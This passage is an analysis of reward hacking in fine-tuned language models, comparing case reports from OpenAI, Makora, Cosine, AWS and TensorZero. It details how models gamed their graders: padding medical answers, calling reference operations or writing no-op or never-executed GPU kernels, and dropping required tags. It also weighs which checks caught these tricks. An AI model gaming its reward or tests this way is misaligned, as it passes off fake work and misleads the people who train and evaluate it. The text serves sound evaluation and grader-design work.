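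For the third grader, GPT-4.1 sorted each answer into one of six levels of clinical similarity, which determined 90% of the score. Spelling similarity determined the other 10%. OpenAI used the exploiting model's own answers to design and check the new prompt, which is a good way to build a stress test. But the prompt still has no rule against extra text. If GPT-4.1 rates a padded answer as naming the right concept, the padding lowers the score by at most 10 points. OpenAI acknowledges that "some verbosity crept in".

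After training with this grader, OpenAI scored three sets of answers to the 100 test questions from each model:

| Model | Average on the third grader | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained o4-mini | 0.67 | 0.65 to 0.68 |
| Tuned o4-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 to 0.72 |
| o3 | 0.68 | 0.65 to 0.71 |

The gain of about 5 points was measured with the same grader that supplied the reward. OpenAI doesn't give the padding model's score on this grader, so the table can't show how much of the problem the repair fixed.

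The guide does include a check by a different grader, apparently by accident. After training, it shows several answers with scores it attributes to the third grader, but the scores fit the first grader's formula exactly. The chart that follows seems to use the first grader too. In that chart, the tuned model's average score is slightly lower than the untrained model's, and its exact matches fall from 24 to 20. OpenAI interprets the chart as a sign of stronger medical reasoning.

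The first grader marks down valid rewording, so this doesn't show that the model got worse. But the only evidence of improvement comes from the training grader. The tuned model also used about four times as many reasoning tokens, 1,820 per answer instead of 424.

### Customer stories from OpenAI's talks

The most detailed customer story is about Makora, which OpenAI's speakers call Mako. The company trained GPT-5 to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Hang and Zhou (2025), two members of OpenAI's fine-tuning team, say in their talk *Agent Reinforcement Fine Tuning* that Makora noticed early in training that the model was exploiting the reward. Makora read the model's attempts and found seven tricks.

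Makora's own paper lists six. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, also give the reward formula. An incorrect kernel earns 0, and a correct one earns

reward = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(speedup − 0.8))

where the speedup is relative to code from a standard compiler. A correct kernel that only equals the compiler's speed earns 0.55.

The prompt includes a working reference program built from PyTorch's standard operations. A model can get the right output every time by calling those operations instead of writing its own kernel. Untrained GPT-5 wrote a correct kernel on 43.7% of the benchmark's problems. At that rate, if every correct program ran at the compiler's speed, honest attempts would score 0.24 on average, compared with 0.55 for the shortcut.

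Calling the standard operation was one of the six tricks. The others were

- passing the finished result through a kernel that copies it unchanged;
- using kernels to add zeros or multiply by ones;
- running a kernel and discarding its output;
- putting the kernel behind a condition that never lets it run;
- writing a kernel and never calling it.

Makora added two checks. A program traces which functions the code refers to, and the reward is zero if none of them is a custom kernel. GPT-5 then looks for known and new tricks in the code that passes. As Tehrani and colleagues describe it, the tracing can catch only two of the six known tricks, because in the other four the code does refer to a custom kernel. Catching those four depends on GPT-5, and the model it is checking was itself trained from GPT-5.

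The tuned model's correctness rose to 77.0% on the 264 benchmark problems, but the paper doesn't report how often the model exploited the reward before or after the repair. Makora also had to fix the benchmark because some of the original problems had solutions that filled in a constant or did nothing.

A stress test would probably have caught the simplest trick, copying text from the prompt, because that was one of the eight kinds of bad answer suggested earlier. It's less clear whether anyone would have thought to test for the condition that never lets the kernel run.

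The other clear case is Cosine, which builds coding agents for large companies. It first gave its model partial credit for trying things. Hang and Zhou say the results were poor because the model began to optimise its coding style and tone. Cosine then gave no reward unless the code passed its tests. Code that passed could earn extra credit for style and for the model checking its own work. Successes became rarer, so Cosine used larger batches and more computing power to make sure each batch contained some. In *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, a talk at the QCon AI conference in 2025, Zi and Hang say the tuned agent did well on outside benchmarks, including SWE-bench. Neither talk explains how Cosine spotted the problem or compares the two graders on the same benchmark.

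InfoQ's *OpenAI at QCon AI NYC* quotes Will Hang's general advice to "resolve any edge cases in your grader" and to prefer continuous rewards to binary ones. In the talk itself, Hang says that reward hacking happens "all the time". Hang works with many customers, so the remark is informative, but it isn't a measured rate.

Cosine replaced partial credit with a pass/fail test, which seems to contradict the second half of that advice, but the partial credit it dropped could rise without any progress towards working code. Cognition, another customer, trained its agent to choose which files to edit and used a continuous reward, the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of chosen files that are right) and recall (the share of right files that are chosen). If a project has 500 files and five need editing, an agent that picks four of them and one wrong file gets 0.80, while one that lists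 all 500 gets 0.02. This reward would also have defeated the carrier's list of four categories.

According to a machine-written summary of *Build Hour*, an OpenAI session for developers, the financial research company Rogo also had an exploitable grader at first. Zi and Hang describe the same project as a success and mention no exploitation. The summary is too unreliable to count as evidence by itself, so Rogo isn't in the table below.

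### Amazon's runs and a customer-service model that got worse

In Amazon's Nova Forge project on clarifying questions, described earlier, the bonus for short conversations trained the model to do the wrong thing. Another part of the reward never varied, so the model could learn nothing from it. A customer who watched only the total reward could have missed both flaws.

In the SageMaker run, where the model dropped a required tag, an outside measure directly contradicted the grader, as in Su's run and the November 2026 retrieval study. Scoring the same untagged answer with both parsers before training could also have revealed the flaw.

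In *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, Jesson, writing for the software company TensorZero, reports fine-tuning o4-mini on three tasks. Training improved data extraction and work in a computer terminal but made a customer-service agent worse than the untrained model. Testing on τ-bench, an outside benchmark, revealed the decline. The lower score could come from exploitation, overfitting or some other damage, and Jesson's summary doesn't identify the cause.

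### The runs compared

| Run | Grader | Exploit | Check that exposed it | When | Repair | Was the repair tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, medical answers | GPT-4.1 with a points rubric | Padded a one-phrase answer | Reading outputs, apparently | After scores had jumped; step not given | New rubric based on clinical meaning | Only with the new grader; some padding remained |
| Makora, GPU kernels | Code that measured correctness and speed | Used existing operations or pointless kernels | Reading the model's attempts | Early in training | Code tracing and a GPT-5 judge | Correctness rose; no exploitation rate given |
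| Cosine, coding agent | Partial credit for trying things | Improved style and tone instead of working code | Not stated; results were poor | Not stated | No reward unless tests pass | Good benchmark results; no comparison with the old grader |
| AWS, clarifying questions | Reward with several parts | Guessed at once to keep conversations short | Unclear | Unclear | Revised reward | Later model asked questions, but its programs barely improved |
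| AWS, SageMaker | Parser looser than the benchmark's | Dropped a required tag | Benchmark score | Unclear | Match the parser to the evaluation | Unclear |
| Jesson, customer service | Unclear | None identified | Outside benchmark | After training | Unclear | Unclear |

Microsoft's gap of 0.24 isn't in the table because it shows only that two graders disagreed.

The timing column is nearly empty. AWS's figure of about 30 steps for identifying most failures covers only the failures it found, and Microsoft's Copilot team took two weeks to notice one.

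### How far to trust these accounts

The table omits flaws that were fixed before training, because they don't appear in reports of training runs. This omission makes the table seem to favour reading outputs and independent evaluation over testing the grader first. Suppose customers' graders contain 100 flaws. Tests before training find 70, reading outputs finds 20, and nobody finds the other 10. Every published account of exploitation would then describe a flaw found by reading outputs, even though testing found more than three times as many.

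The 10 exploits that nobody finds are a problem for the other checks. Padded answers and kernels that add zero are easy to recognise once somebody looks. A model that had learned to misstate a compensation policy in confident prose might go into use, and its provider might advertise it as a success. Reported exploits are therefore probably cruder than average, which makes reading look more effective than it is.

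The speakers also had a service to promote, and some details in their talk differ from the written account. OpenAI's staff said that Makora needed only about 100 training prompts. In one experiment that Tehrani and colleagues report, training on 100 random problems raised correctness from 36% to 41%, while training on 1,000 raised it to 58%. Training on a different set of 100 raised it to 57%, but those problems came from the benchmark itself.

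OpenAI's medical example is valuable because it includes a check that failed, which few accounts do. The grader ranked ordinary answers correctly and was still exploited. This one case is enough to show that testing with ordinary answers before training is not sufficient.

It is less certain that a stress test would have been enough. It could have caught the padding, the copied reference code and the missing tag, which are all easy to write down in advance. But exploits look obvious once you have read about them, and Makora's list includes tricks that a tester might well have missed.

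The accounts do support a short trial run. OpenAI recommends checking for exploitation in a small job before scaling up. Jesson paid $65, including grading, for a job with ten training examples, so a trial can cost far less than the $5,000 at which Microsoft pauses a job. The customer can read the results, add any exploit to the stress test, repair the grader and start again from the untrained model. A short trial won't reveal an exploit that takes hundreds of steps to appear, such as the one in Su's run, so someone still has to read outputs during the full job.

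The evidence that the exploits were real is stronger than the evidence that the repairs worked. OpenAI measured its repair with the repaired grader, Makora published no exploitation rate, and Cosine's benchmark results don't isolate the effect of its new reward. A customer who copies one of these repairs should therefore repeat the stress test and the independent evaluation. These accounts can't show how common exploitation is among hosted customers or which check catches the most.
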